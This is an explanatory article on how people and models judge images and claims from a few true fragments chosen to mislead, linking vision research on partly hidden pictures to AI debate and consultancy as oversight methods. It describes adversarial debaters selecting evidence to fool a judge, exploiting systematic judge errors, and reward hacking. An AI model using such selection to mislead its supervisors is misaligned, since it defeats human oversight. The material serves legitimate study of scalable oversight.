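# How people judge images and claims from fragments chosen to mislead them

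## What it means to judge from chosen fragments

People often decide what is true from a small part of the evidence, often chosen by somebody with a stake in the answer. Jurors see the exhibits that lawyers choose to bring, and newspaper readers see the two sentences of a speech that an editor kept. A selection like this can mislead without containing anything false. Vision scientists have studied what people recognize in partly covered pictures, and economists have studied how people read one-sided disclosures. Since 2018, AI researchers have asked whether a person or a weak model could use a few pieces of evidence to judge an argument between stronger AI systems.

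A judge has to say whether a covered photograph shows a cat or a dog. Two parties can see the whole photograph, and between them they uncover four small squares. One party wins if the judge says "cat", the other if the judge says "dog". If the picture shows a brown tabby in a red collar asleep on a lawn, the party arguing for the cat would uncover the whiskers and the tip of an ear, while the party arguing for the dog would uncover the collar and a patch of brown flank. If the dog party chose all four squares, the judge would see a collar, some grass and two patches of fur. "Dog" would then be a reasonable answer, even though every square is a genuine piece of the photograph.

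From here on, a *fragment* is any small true part of an image or text that a judge sees without the rest. The *judge* is the person or model that must decide what is true from the fragments. The *mask* is the pattern that determines which cells of an image are visible (here, a sheet with four holes).

### Chance, helper, adversary

The four squares can be chosen at random, by a helper who wants the judge to answer correctly, or by an adversary who wants the judge to answer wrongly. If the photograph is divided into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, there are about 175 million possible masks, or ways to uncover four squares. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge would answer correctly on 80% of them. A helper who knows the judge well needs to find only one of the 140 million masks that lead to a correct answer, and an equally informed adversary only one of the 35 million that lead to a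 wrong one. With the same judge, photograph and number of squares, accuracy is therefore 80% for random masks, which is the average over all masks, but a helper can raise it to the maximum of 100% and an adversary can lower it to the minimum of 0%.

Real adversaries don't push the judge's accuracy all the way down to the minimum, because they cannot try every mask and have to guess how the judge will react. But the average accuracy under random masks is a poor guide to how far they will lower it. An average of 80% over a set of photographs could come from a judge who is right on every mask for four photographs in five and wrong on every mask for the rest, in which case an adversary gains nothing by choosing the mask. The same average could come from a judge who is wrong on 20% of the masks for every photograph, and a good enough adversary would always beat that judge.

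This matters for reading the vision literature, because most experiments on partly hidden pictures draw the mask at random. A common method, called Bubbles, lays an opaque sheet over a picture and opens soft-edged round holes in it at random positions. The features that show through keep their true shape, as *The dual nature of the human face* points out, so the viewer sees fragments in exactly the sense used here. After many trials the experimenter can work out which regions raise accuracy when they happen to show. That is knowledge about the average mask, and it does not transfer directly to an adversary, who would keep precisely those regions covered. (It is useful to the adversary, though: a map of what people rely on doubles as a list of what to hide.)

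A judge who has only seen fragments chosen by a helper can perform very well and still be very easy to fool. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) set up an image classifier with a helper called Merlin, an adversary called Morgana and a judge called Arthur, who does not know which of the two sent a given fragment. They imagine pictures of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both. If Merlin always sends a piece of sea for a boat and a piece of sky for an island, Arthur learns the code and scores perfectly, although neither fragment shows a boat or an island. Morgana can then send the sky from a boat picture, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur can defend himself by saying "don't know" to ambiguous fragments, which forces Merlin to send something that Morgana could not have used. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025)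 applies the same game to masks that let through a fixed number of higher-level concepts, again without telling the judge who chose them.

### Debate and consultancy

AI developers care about this because they train models partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the outputs they prefer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These raters end up rewarding code that looks right. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of rewarding the right behavior when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves.

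In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using capable systems to check one another. In a *debate*, two informed parties state rival answers and take turns arguing in short statements, and a less informed judge decides which one wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an honest debater can usually expose a dishonest one, and training systems to win also trains them to be honest. In the intended version, neither debater has to lie and both may give the same answer, but experimenters usually assign one of them the false side to test whether honesty wins.

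Some questions concern things too big to show in full, such as a gigantic image or the whole internet. The debaters instead reveal small parts, which Irving and colleagues insist must be genuine, because a judge can't settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. They tested an extreme version in which a neural network judged handwritten digits from four or six pixels. The hidden picture represents whatever the stronger system understands and its supervisor does not. A *sparse-evidence debate* is any debate of this sort, where the judge sees only a few fragments chosen by the debaters.

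The text version is similar. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave people a question about a science fiction story they had not read and two possible answers. The debaters had read the story and could each quote up to 250 characters of it per round, with the quotes marked as verbatim. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so together the debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

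Michael and colleagues compared this with *consultancy*, in which a single informed consultant chooses the evidence for an answer. A coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer or the wrong one, and the judge can ask questions but hears from no opponent. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, where one person hears from one expert who may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy, except that no coin flip decides which answer the chatbot defends.

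Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) criticize the coin flip in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, arguing that making a consultant defend an answer it would never endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak, and therefore debate artificially strong. This is a fair objection to using consultancy as a baseline, but those forced cases are the useful ones for studying how selection misleads. A consultant with the wrong answer is an adversary who picks every fragment the judge sees, a consultant with the right answer is a helper who does the same, and a debate splits the choice between the two.

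### Why the judge may be a model

Irving and colleagues expected people to be too slow and expensive to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it handle most cases. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analyzed only 507 decisions by people but more than 75,000 by language models. Training needs even more verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate on mathematics problems and polled a weaker judge model eight times for each attempt.

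Using a model as a stand-in for a human judge adds a second source of error. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) distinguish the gap between human judgment and the truth from the gap between the simulated judge and the human one. They expect random errors in either to average out over training, but worry about systematic errors, which debaters can learn to exploit. The second gap can be sizable even when the simulated judge is accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged debates with 78.5% accuracy, against 70.1% for the people themselves. That made the models better supervisors but imperfect imitations, so fragments that fooled them might well not fool people, and vice versa.

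### Measuring exploitability

*Exploitability* is how far a judge's accuracy falls when an adversary, and not chance, picks the same number of fragments, with the same answer options:

exploitability = accuracy under random fragments − accuracy under adversarial fragments

The definition covers only the choice of evidence, but wording can also mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) shifted people's verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points through the style and arrangement of the arguments, without changing the underlying evidence. A debater who both selects evidence and argues from it can mislead in both ways at once, so an experiment on selection has to separate its effect from that of wording.

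In a *forced choice*, the judge must pick one of the listed answers and cannot abstain. Accuracy is then compared with the *chance level*, the accuracy that blind guessing would reach. In *The Deceptively Simple N170 Reflects Network Information Processing Mechanisms*, observers looked through ten small random openings and reported either a face or visual noise. Half the trials contained a face, so chance was 50%. *Abnormal visual representations associated with confusion of perceived facial expression in schizophrenia* describes a task with four possible emotions, so chance was 25%. Forced choice suits comparisons between people and models because cautious and bold judges have to answer the same questions. It also removes the option to abstain, which protected Arthur.

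Here is an invented example with two answer options, so a chance level of 50%.

| Judge | Random fragments | Adversarial fragments | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

By this definition, the person is easier to exploit, with a drop of 20 points compared with the model's 15. But the person fell from 30 points above chance to 10 above, while the model fell from 10 above to 5 below. The drop only makes sense alongside the two accuracies that produce it, because a judge that is poor to begin with has less accuracy to lose. A judge who ignores the fragments and guesses has an exploitability of zero.

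Giving the weaker judge more fragments can bring two judges to the same starting level, but it also increases the number of fragments the adversary can choose. Vision researchers routinely make a similar adjustment. In the four-emotion task, a program kept changing the number of openings so that each participant stayed at 75% correct. With an adversary, extra squares provide more material for building a false impression, and perhaps also more chances to reveal the truth. If two judges see different numbers of fragments, a difference between their results could therefore come from either the judges or the number of fragments. Michael and colleagues faced the same issue and doubled the consultant's quotation limit, so that a round of consultancy could uncover as much text as a round of debate.

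The answer options have to match for a similar reason. With ten options, blind guessing gets 10% and the adversary wins if the judge lands on any of nine wrong answers; with two, guessing gets 50% and the adversary has to sell one particular falsehood. (In the 2018 pixel experiment the judge had ten digits to choose from under random pixels but only two in the main version of the debate, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable.)

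Viewing time also needs to be held fixed, because a person's exploitability could be quite different after a half-second glimpse than after a minute. Experimenters often use *time-limited viewing*, in which the picture or text disappears after a set interval, to find out what people can do before they can look again and reconsider. The time limit can change the result completely. Michael and colleagues drew their questions from a set that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story, and that every reader got right with unlimited time. In the four-emotion task, by contrast, the face stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

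### Two rival expectations

People may resist adversarial selection better than models do because they need to see meaningful parts before they judge. On this view, a person recognizes a cat from an eye or a paw but doesn't settle on an answer from four scraps of fur. An adversary limited to true fragments would then have trouble misleading people, since meaningful parts mostly favor the right answer. A network trained on random masks gives each answer a score from any handful of pixels, meaningful or not, so an adversary can search for the handful with the most misleading score.

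Or people may yield because they ignore how somebody selected the evidence. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial share of participants ignored numbers missing from their screens, even though they knew the computer's rule for leaving them out. In a simpler task, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, found little neglect among people who knew the exact rule and a lot among people who knew only that some of the evidence was missing. A judge in a debate is closer to the second group, because the debaters want to win but the judge doesn't know their exact rule for choosing squares. A model trained on random masks makes the same mistake because every mask in its training was a fair sample. A model trained on the debaters' own selections could learn to discount them.

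Nobody can settle this by reasoning alone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) treats debate as an amplifier that would make strong judges better and weak judges worse, but leaves open which kind people are. The two expectations imply different levels of accuracy. A person who sees nothing meaningful and has to answer anyway will guess, so accuracy should fall toward chance and roughly stop there. A person who takes the collar and the fur for a fair sample of the photograph will say "dog" and believe it, so accuracy can fall far below chance. A result near 50% would not prove that people were guessing, though, because most of Enke's participants with a consistent approach either corrected fully for the missing numbers or did not correct at all, and a mixture of such people can also average about 50%.

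## Which parts of an image people use when most of it is hidden

An adversary has to know which parts of a picture people rely on before covering them. Asking people doesn't help much, because they recognize a friend's face at once without knowing which parts of it they used. Experiments that hide a picture except for what shows through random openings can reveal which parts people use.

### Opening holes at random

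*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced the method of random openings and tried it on faces. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) describes an experiment of this kind with 45 students at the University of Glasgow. It used ten faces, five male and five female, each with a neutral and a happy expression and all with similar hair and lighting. Participants first learned the ten names until they could go through the set twice without a mistake. Fifteen then named the faces, fifteen judged whether each face was male or female, and fifteen judged whether it was expressive or neutral.

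On each trial, the participant looked at a face through random soft-edged holes in a grey cover, pressed a key to answer and got no feedback. A program changed the number of holes to keep accuracy at 75%, because if a participant got everything right, every part of the face would look equally useful. Each participant did 1,000 trials, and Bonnar and colleagues analyzed the last 500, when they all knew the faces and procedure well.

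The holes also varied in how much detail they let through. The program split each face into layers, from blurry patches of light and dark to fine lines, and opened separate holes in five of them. A participant might see a sharp corner of an eye next to a blurred mouth. (A sixth layer, the blurriest, stayed visible throughout, because an earlier study had found that it gave no clue to identity.)

To turn the answers into a map, the program kept two running totals for each layer. One added up the masks from all trials, and the other added up only the masks from trials with a correct answer. For any point *x* of the picture,

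P(*x*) = C(*x*) / T(*x*)

where T(*x*) is the number of trials that showed *x*, and C(*x*) is the number of those trials that the participant got right. (A point on the soft edge of a hole counts as partly visible.) P(*x*) is therefore the participant's accuracy when *x* was showing. If all regions were equally useful, P would be 0.75 everywhere, so the useful regions are the ones reliably above that.

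In an invented example, a face is divided into four cells, containing the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth, and each mask uncovers two of them. Ann sees each of the six possible masks ten times and says each time whether the face is male or female.

| Visible cells | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Forehead and eyes | 9 |
| Forehead and nose | 5 |
| Forehead and mouth | 6 |
| Eyes and nose | 9 |
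| Eyes and mouth | 10 |
| Nose and mouth | 6 |

Ann gets 45 of the 60 trials right, which is 75%. The eyes were visible on 30 trials, and she got 9 + 9 + 10 = 28 of those right, so P is 28/30, or 93%. The same calculation gives 22/30 (73%) for the mouth and 20/30 (67%) for both the forehead and the nose. Only the eyes stand out on Ann's map.

### The useful region changes with the question

Bonnar and colleagues found that people needed 33 holes on average to name a face, 20 to tell whether it was male or female, and 15 to tell whether it was expressive. Part of this difference comes from the number of answer options. People naming faces had ten names to choose from, so they were less likely to guess correctly and needed more information from the image to reach 75% correct.

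The maps also differed between the three groups. People who named faces used both eyes, the mouth and the chin. People who judged whether a face was male or female relied mostly on the eye on the left of the picture, and used the mouth only in the blurrier layers. People who judged expression used the mouth and largely ignored the eyes. Overall, the nose mattered less than the eyes and mouth. All three groups saw the same faces, so the difference came from what they had to decide. An adversary therefore can't work from a fixed list of important parts. Covering the mouth would make it hard to spot a smile, but would leave both eyes visible to someone trying to name the face.

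People didn't simply use the parts where the pictures differed most. Bonnar and colleagues wrote a program that compared the visible pixels with the same pixels in stored faces and chose the closest match. They tested it the same way, adding visual noise to lower its accuracy to 75%. The regions that helped it overlapped only partly with those that helped the participants. The program was far simpler than a modern neural network, but the result shows that two judges can be equally accurate on random masks while relying on different parts of the face.

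Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin (2002) also used the maps to work out where people should direct their attention in each task (*Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information*). Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues (2026) use the same method to study the more basic task of detecting a face (*The eyes are central to face detection*).

A group's average map can hide large differences between its members. Royer, Blais and colleagues (2018), in *Greater reliance on the eye region predicts better face recognition ability*, gave fifty people six tests of face and object recognition and used Bubbles to map what each person relied on. The better recognizers made more use of the eyes, especially the eye on the viewer's left. Use of this region accounted for about 20% of the variation in face recognition ability. Covering the eyes might therefore impair a good recognizer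 more than a poor one. An adversary who chose masks from the group map would be targeting an average person, and could do better by learning about the particular judge.

### What a random-mask map leaves out

Suppose Ben does the same 60 trials as Ann. On the six masks, in the order of the table, he gets 10, 3, 7, 10, 8 and 7 right. He also gets 45 in total, and his map is identical to Ann's, with 93% for the eyes, 73% for the mouth and 67% each for the forehead and nose. But an adversary who uncovers the forehead and nose brings Ann down to 50%, the level of guessing, and Ben down to 30%. If these scores reflect their real accuracy, Ann's exploitability is 25 points and Ben's is 45. Something about that forehead and nose together misleads Ben, but the map doesn't show it because it averages across masks.

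An experimenter could find Ben's weakness by looking at each mask separately. That is easy with six masks, but when each mask has twenty holes in random places, the same combination almost never appears twice.

A second gap concerns regions that sway people without helping them. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, analyzed Bubbles using a simple model of an observer who gives each point of the picture a weight, adds up the weighted evidence with some random error, and answers according to the total. For such an observer, how strongly a point shows up on the map depends on a product:

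weight the observer gives the point × difference between the two possible pictures at that point

Where the two pictures are the same, the product is zero however much weight the observer gives the point. Murray and Gold cite several experiments in which people's answers depended on such points, including irrelevant landmarks in a task that involved judging whether lines were aligned.

Suppose that half the cats and half the dogs in an experiment wear collars, like the cat in the earlier example, and that seeing a collar pushes people toward "dog". With the collar visible, they might be right on 95% of the dogs and 55% of the cats. The average is 75%, so the collar looks neutral on the map. But an adversary trying to convince people that a photograph of a cat shows a dog would uncover the collar immediately.

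Sorting the trials by the answer people gave, rather than by whether it was right, would reveal the collar's influence. Murray and Gold prefer a similar method called *reverse correlation*, in which researchers add random visual noise to the whole picture and check which patterns of noise went with which answers. They argue that it recovers much more about what influences an observer, which is also what an adversary would want to know.

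Murray and Gold also object that Bubbles can change how people look at a picture. When only a few random parts are visible, people use whichever part is there, and this may differ from what they do with a whole picture. Gosselin and Schyns responded with an experiment on faces in which the two methods gave roughly similar results. Murray and Gold disputed the analysis and pointed to their own counterexample, a task of telling fat shapes from thin ones. The objection is serious for anyone using Bubbles to study ordinary vision, but it matters less here because a judge in a sparse-evidence debate has to rely on whatever is showing.

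### Joining scattered pieces

Bubbles scores each region separately, but people can also recognize something from pieces that mean nothing on their own. A few short strokes can look like a frying pan if they line up along its outline. Vision scientists call this *contour integration*.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested how well 50 people and more than 1,000 neural networks could recognize objects from fragmented outlines. They replaced the outlines of everyday objects, such as cups, boots and lamps, with separate small marks. The fullest version had as many marks as would fit along the outline without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% of that number. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose among 12 kinds of object, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

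People scored about 50% when they saw only 35% of the marks. They saw the sparsest pictures first, so practice could have helped them on the fuller ones, but ten newcomers who saw only the fullest set of marks did just as well.

Lonnqvist and colleagues first tested 621 networks without extra training, by translating their usual labels into the 12 categories, and few scored above chance. They then trained a simple readout for all 1,038 networks, using 120 extra fragmented pictures at each level of sparseness. This raised the scores considerably, but the networks still gained much less than people from additional marks. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of marks added about 20 percentage points for people, 6 for networks with the extra training, and 3 for networks without it.

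With 12% of the marks showing, the networks with extra training were roughly as accurate as people. People pulled ahead only as more marks appeared, so their advantage was largest when there were many marks to join up. A judge in a sparse-evidence debate is closer to the 12% condition.

The advantage is not unique to humans. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human accuracy without extra training, though it probably helped that it had no 200-millisecond limit. Among the other networks, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (0.81), while the type of network made relatively little difference. Only networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human accuracy.

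To check that people were joining the marks, Lonnqvist and colleagues showed half of them short lines that followed the direction of the outline and the other half plain dots. Lines give more information about which marks belong together, and people did much better with them. The networks also did better with lines, but by a smaller margin, and those with a larger margin recognized more objects overall. Small networks that the researchers trained on fragmented pictures developed the same advantage, but were slightly less accurate on ordinary color photographs.

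### Pictures with something hidden in them

More recent tests use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,813 pictures in which something is fragmented, disguised or worked into another scene. In one, the white ornaments on a park bench under cherry blossom spell "Faith". Eleven models averaged 18.68% across the twelve kinds of picture, and the best reached 29.69%. Seven people averaged 66.43% on a sample of 120 pictures. The models averaged 78.39% on ordinary photographs of animals, so they had little trouble recognizing animals in plain view.

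The averages hide very different results for different kinds of picture:

| What the viewer has to find | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| Chinese phrase with strokes missing | 62.9% | 78.1% |
| Animal drawn with typed characters | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 57.1% | 7.9% |
| English phrase hidden in a scene | 88.6% | 17.5% |
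| Animal hidden in a scene | 80.0% | 5.0% |

The people had some advantages. Before the test, Pu and colleagues removed pictures whose hidden content people could not recognize, along with damaged ones. Any picture that a model could have solved but a person couldn't was therefore likely to disappear. Of 800 candidate pictures made of black and white patches, only 306 survived. Screening can't explain the whole gap, though, because all 114 pictures with hidden English phrases survived it, and the gap there was 71 points. (Choosing to hide phrases in a way that people can read also favors people, of course.)

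The human sample was small, with seven people and only 35 answers for each kind of picture. The people also answered different questions from those in the main model test, so Pu and colleagues gave three models the same 60-question form that two of the people had completed. The models scored between 18% and 30%, while the two people averaged 67%. This rules out the wording of the questions as the main explanation for the gap, but the comparison includes only two people.

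In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap between people and models with written words. They cut Chinese characters in half and fused the halves of different characters. For English words, they printed the two halves on top of each other in red and green. Ten people read everything correctly, while the best models read about 5% of the Chinese idioms and 20% of the English words.

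But Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), in *Semantic Apertures*, hid objects in another way and got mixed results. Their pictures look like a fogged mirror with a clear patch wiped in the shape of an object, such as a guitar. Through the patch the viewer sees part of an unrelated scene. On the same 498 pictures, with ten answer options, people scored 69.9%, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna 51.6% and Google's gemini-3.8-flash 79.3%, so people aren't always better than models at finding a shape under distracting content. Both models were newer than the OpenAI and Google models in GestaltBench, but newer models don't always do better. In GestaltBench, GPT-4o recognized 47% of the animals drawn with typed characters, and the later GPT-5.5 recognized under 1%.

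The test with sparse black and white patches is probably the relevant comparison for judging fragments. Many of the other tasks require the viewer to look past a complete and convincing scene, but a judge who sees four squares has no such scene. The best model beat the human participants on the sparse patches, and GPT-4o nearly matched people on the fragmented outlines. These results give little reason to think that people are generally better than the best models at joining sparse pieces of a picture, although people are clearly better than most older networks.

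Even a model that matches people on accuracy may fail on different pictures. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes, with 16 possible answers. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as similar to people in which silhouettes they got wrong as people were to one another. An adversary who found silhouettes that confuse one of the other models couldn't assume that they would also confuse people.

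### When the pieces make a false whole

A judge who is good at joining pieces is probably harder to mislead. Such a judge needs fewer pieces to recognize the true object, so an adversary has to avoid uncovering any set that lines up along the object's outline. If an honest opponent can also uncover squares, each additional piece of outline helps this judge more than it would help a judge who is worse at joining them. Lonnqvist and colleagues' curves suggest how large the benefit could be, at least when there are enough pieces.

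In their experiment, however, all the marks came from the outline of the object that people had to name, so joining them could only help. An adversary would look for true pieces that join up into something else. In the photograph of the cat, the curve of its back might continue into the edge of a flowerbed and look like a dog's muzzle. A judge who can join the two would see a dog, while one who can't would see fur and soil and have to guess.

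There is some evidence that the ability to fill in the hidden parts of objects goes together with the ability to see illusory shapes. Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2026), in *Seeing what is not there*, trained neural networks on pictures of overlapping shapes. Some learned to mark only the visible parts of each shape, and others also learned to fill in the parts behind an obstacle. The researchers then tested both groups on a classic illusion, in which discs with pieces cut out are arranged so that people see a shape in the middle that isn't drawn. The networks that had learned to fill in hidden parts detected 27.8% of these illusory shapes, compared with 16.2% for those that hadn't.

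Neither group of networks detected an illusory shape in any of 123 control pictures, where people generally see none either, so the first group wasn't simply detecting shapes everywhere. Both groups were also about equally good at recognizing ordinary shapes. Learning to complete real objects seems to have made the networks more likely to complete ones that weren't there. But these were small networks tested on simple geometry, and even the better group missed most of the illusions.

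Large models make mistakes of this kind too. GLM-5V-Turbo had the highest average score of the eleven models Pu and colleagues tested, but when they showed it a cow drawn with typed characters, it described a portrait of a person with shoulder-length hair. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) reports that vision models respond to illusory faces in objects, and that several label such faces as human where people see an animal or a cartoon.

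An adversary can still mislead a judge that doesn't join pieces at all, by searching for scattered pixels that happen to work. People may also recognize a single fragment without joining it to others. One example is a *minimal recognizable configuration*, a crop that people can name but can no longer recognize if it gets slightly smaller or blurrier.

How often an adversary could build a false whole from fragments depends on the picture. Salvatella and colleagues could place their discs wherever the illusion required, but a debater who uncovers squares of a photograph can't move what they show. The cat's back and the flowerbed must already meet in the right place. A debater with only four squares to uncover may find few such coincidences.

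## How small a piece of an image people can still recognize

An adversary who can't find pieces that join into a false whole can still show people pieces too small or blurry to recognize. To do this, the adversary needs to know how much of an object people must see to recognize it.

### Cutting a picture down until people fail

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, searched for the smallest pieces of a picture in which people can still name the object. They started with ten greyscale pictures, each showing a different kind of object, such as a horse, a ship or an eagle. They made five versions of each picture, each reduced by 20%. Four were crops that kept one corner and trimmed the two opposite sides, and the fifth showed the same area at lower resolution. If at least half of the people who saw a version could name the object, the researchers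 reduced that version in the same five ways and showed the results to new participants. They stopped when they reached a *minimal recognizable configuration*, or minimal crop, which is a piece that at least half of the participants could name but whose five reduced versions all fell below that threshold.

On their project page, Ullman and colleagues report that about 14,000 people took part online and judged 3,553 different pieces. Each person saw only one piece of each picture, so nobody could use a larger piece of the horse as a clue to a smaller one. Participants could look for as long as they liked. The researchers enlarged every piece to the same size, so small pieces contained less but weren't harder to see. The search ended with single connected pieces, unlike Bubbles, which scatters its holes at random.

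In *What Takes the Brain so Long* (Benoni, Harari and Ullman, 2020), the smallest crops people could still recognize averaged about 15 samples a side, where a sample is roughly a pixel's worth of real detail. The whole pictures were 50 samples a side, so a crop of that size held about 9% of the samples (225 of 2,500).

Below that size, recognition often fell sharply. *Minimal Images Class*, a set of lecture slides by Ullman, gives four examples of a minimal crop and one of its reductions. Recognition fell from 93% to 3%, from 79% to 0%, from 88% to 14%, and from 88% to 16%. The *recognition gap* is the recognition rate for a minimal crop minus the rate for its slightly reduced version. The gap averaged 57 percentage points for whichever of the five reductions lowered recognition most.

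The search was bound to find some gap in recognition, because people had to pass the 50% mark on the crop and miss it on every reduction. A crop that 52% of people could name would have qualified even if 48% could name each of its reductions. Taking the worst of five reductions also makes the average gap larger. But neither effect would produce drops like 93% to 3% if recognition faded slowly. However, the reductions were modest but not tiny, because trimming 20% from both the width and the height removes 36% of the area.

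The part that disappears often seems to be one that people use to make sense of the rest. In a crop of a man's torso, for example, people can point out the tie, shirt and jacket. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) compares minimal crops with their unrecognizable reductions and identifies inner parts, or relations between parts, that the reductions lack. It concludes that people recognize the object and make out its parts together. This fits the expectation that people need meaningful parts before they can judge.

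### What an adversary can do with a sharp drop

A consultant who wants people to miss the horse could uncover most of a minimal crop but leave out the strip they need to recognize it. Everything shown would be part of the horse, but almost no one could identify it. In a debate, the sharp drop in recognition can also help the honest side, because an opponent who uncovers the missing strip could bring recognition back from 3% to 93%.

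Each picture contained about 17 minimal crops on average, and these overlapped heavily. To hide the horse in a visible picture, someone would have to cover part of every minimal crop, which helps explain why people recognize objects behind fences and branches. In a sparse-evidence debate, however, the whole picture starts out covered, so the honest debater has to complete just one minimal crop, and the adversary only has to avoid completing any.

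Four squares may not be enough for a judge to recognize an image. At full resolution, a crop of 15 by 15 samples takes up 30% of the picture's width and 30% of its height, or about 23 squares on a 16 by 16 grid. A sharper photograph would put more detail into each square, but a square that covers only fur would still show only fur. With so few squares, the result may depend on whether the judge can connect separate pieces and on what the judge already knows.

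Prior knowledge can make fragments much easier to recognize. Casile, Cordier and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, showed some of the same pictures to 12 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers determined where recognition failed for each patient and picture. The patients first saw the reduced pieces, then the minimal crops, then the whole pictures, and finally the reduced pieces again. At first, recognition was 87 points lower for the reduced pieces than for the minimal crops. The second time patients saw the reduced pieces, recognition was 78 points higher than the first time, although nobody had told them whether their answers were right.

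A fragment that is unrecognizable on its own can therefore become clear after the judge has seen more, so an honest debater might help the judge recognize an earlier fragment by uncovering a better one. But the patients had seen the whole picture, which a judge in a debate never does, and they may have remembered which object the fragment came from.

A judge in a debate has a different advantage, a list of possible answers, which Ullman and colleagues' participants did not have. Someone who can't name the animal from a patch of brown fur may still be able to say whether it looks more like a cat or a dog. With only two options, people might learn something from pieces that almost nobody could identify without a list.

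### Seeing nothing and seeing the wrong thing

If only 3% of people can name a horse from a fragment of its image, the other 97% may have recognized nothing, or they may have been sure they saw something else, such as a boot. In a forced choice, people who recognized nothing would score near chance, while people who were sure they saw a boot could score far below it.

Benoni and colleagues showed ten minimal crops to 332 students, who could name the object or say they had no idea, and who rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Average confidence was 4.97 when they named the object correctly and 2.82 when they named it incorrectly, so most wrong answers were probably closer to hesitant guesses than to convincing illusions.

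People also seemed to treat a fragment as weaker evidence than a glimpse of the whole object. A separate group of students saw whole objects for a twentieth of a second and named 73% of them, about the same as the 69% that students named from minimal crops with unlimited time. But average confidence in correct answers was 5.7 for the whole objects and 4.9 for the crops.

These results favor the more hopeful of the two expectations, that people who see nothing meaningful fall back on guessing. But the researchers chose these crops because people could recognize them. An adversary would look for the rare fragments that people confidently misread, and an average of 2.82 could easily include some. Benoni and colleagues also don't separate wrong answers from "don't know" responses among the failures, so it is unclear how common misreadings were.

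### Fragments take time

People take much longer to recognize minimal crops than whole objects. Benoni and colleagues varied the viewing time. In the time-limited conditions described below, they followed the crop with a scrambled version of it so that participants couldn't keep using a lingering impression. They also tested crops slightly larger than the minimal ones.

| Viewing time | Minimal crop | Slightly larger crop | Whole object |
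|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0% | not tested | 73% |
| 0.2 seconds | 18% | 34% | 99% |
| 0.5 seconds | 45% | not tested | not tested |
| 1 second | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 seconds | 60% | not tested | not tested |
| Unlimited | 69% | 93% | 100% |

Recognition varied widely between pictures, which the averages don't show. After one second, 94% of students recognized the car, but only 51% recognized the horse even with unlimited time. Between 0.2 seconds and unlimited time, recognition rose from 13% to 91% for the glasses but only from 34% to 46% for the suit.

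Benoni and colleagues doubt that eye movements explain the delay, because the crops were small and appeared in the center of view. They suggest that people guess what the object is and then check whether its parts are where they should be. Casile and colleagues' recordings are consistent with this. While patients looked at minimal crops, signals at first ran mainly from the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe, and the reverse flow became stronger later. With the unrecognizable reductions, the researchers found only the flow from temporal to frontal.

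A time limit that hardly affects how well people recognize whole objects can make them seem much worse at recognizing fragments than they are. At 0.2 seconds, people recognized 99% of whole objects and 18% of minimal crops. Someone with a few seconds per fragment would do much better, at least if the fragments contain enough to recognize. With misleading fragments, extra time could help people notice that the parts don't fit, or it could let them convince themselves of a false interpretation. These experiments didn't test which happens, because every crop came from the object that people had to name.

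### Do networks have the same sharp drop?

Ullman and colleagues also tested computer vision systems of the time, including a deep neural network, on the human minimal crops and their reductions. The recognition gap averaged 14 points for the systems and 71 for people. The human figure covers only pairs in which more than 65% of people recognized the crop and fewer than 20% recognized the reduction, which is probably why it is higher than 57. The researchers concluded that people use features the systems had not learned.

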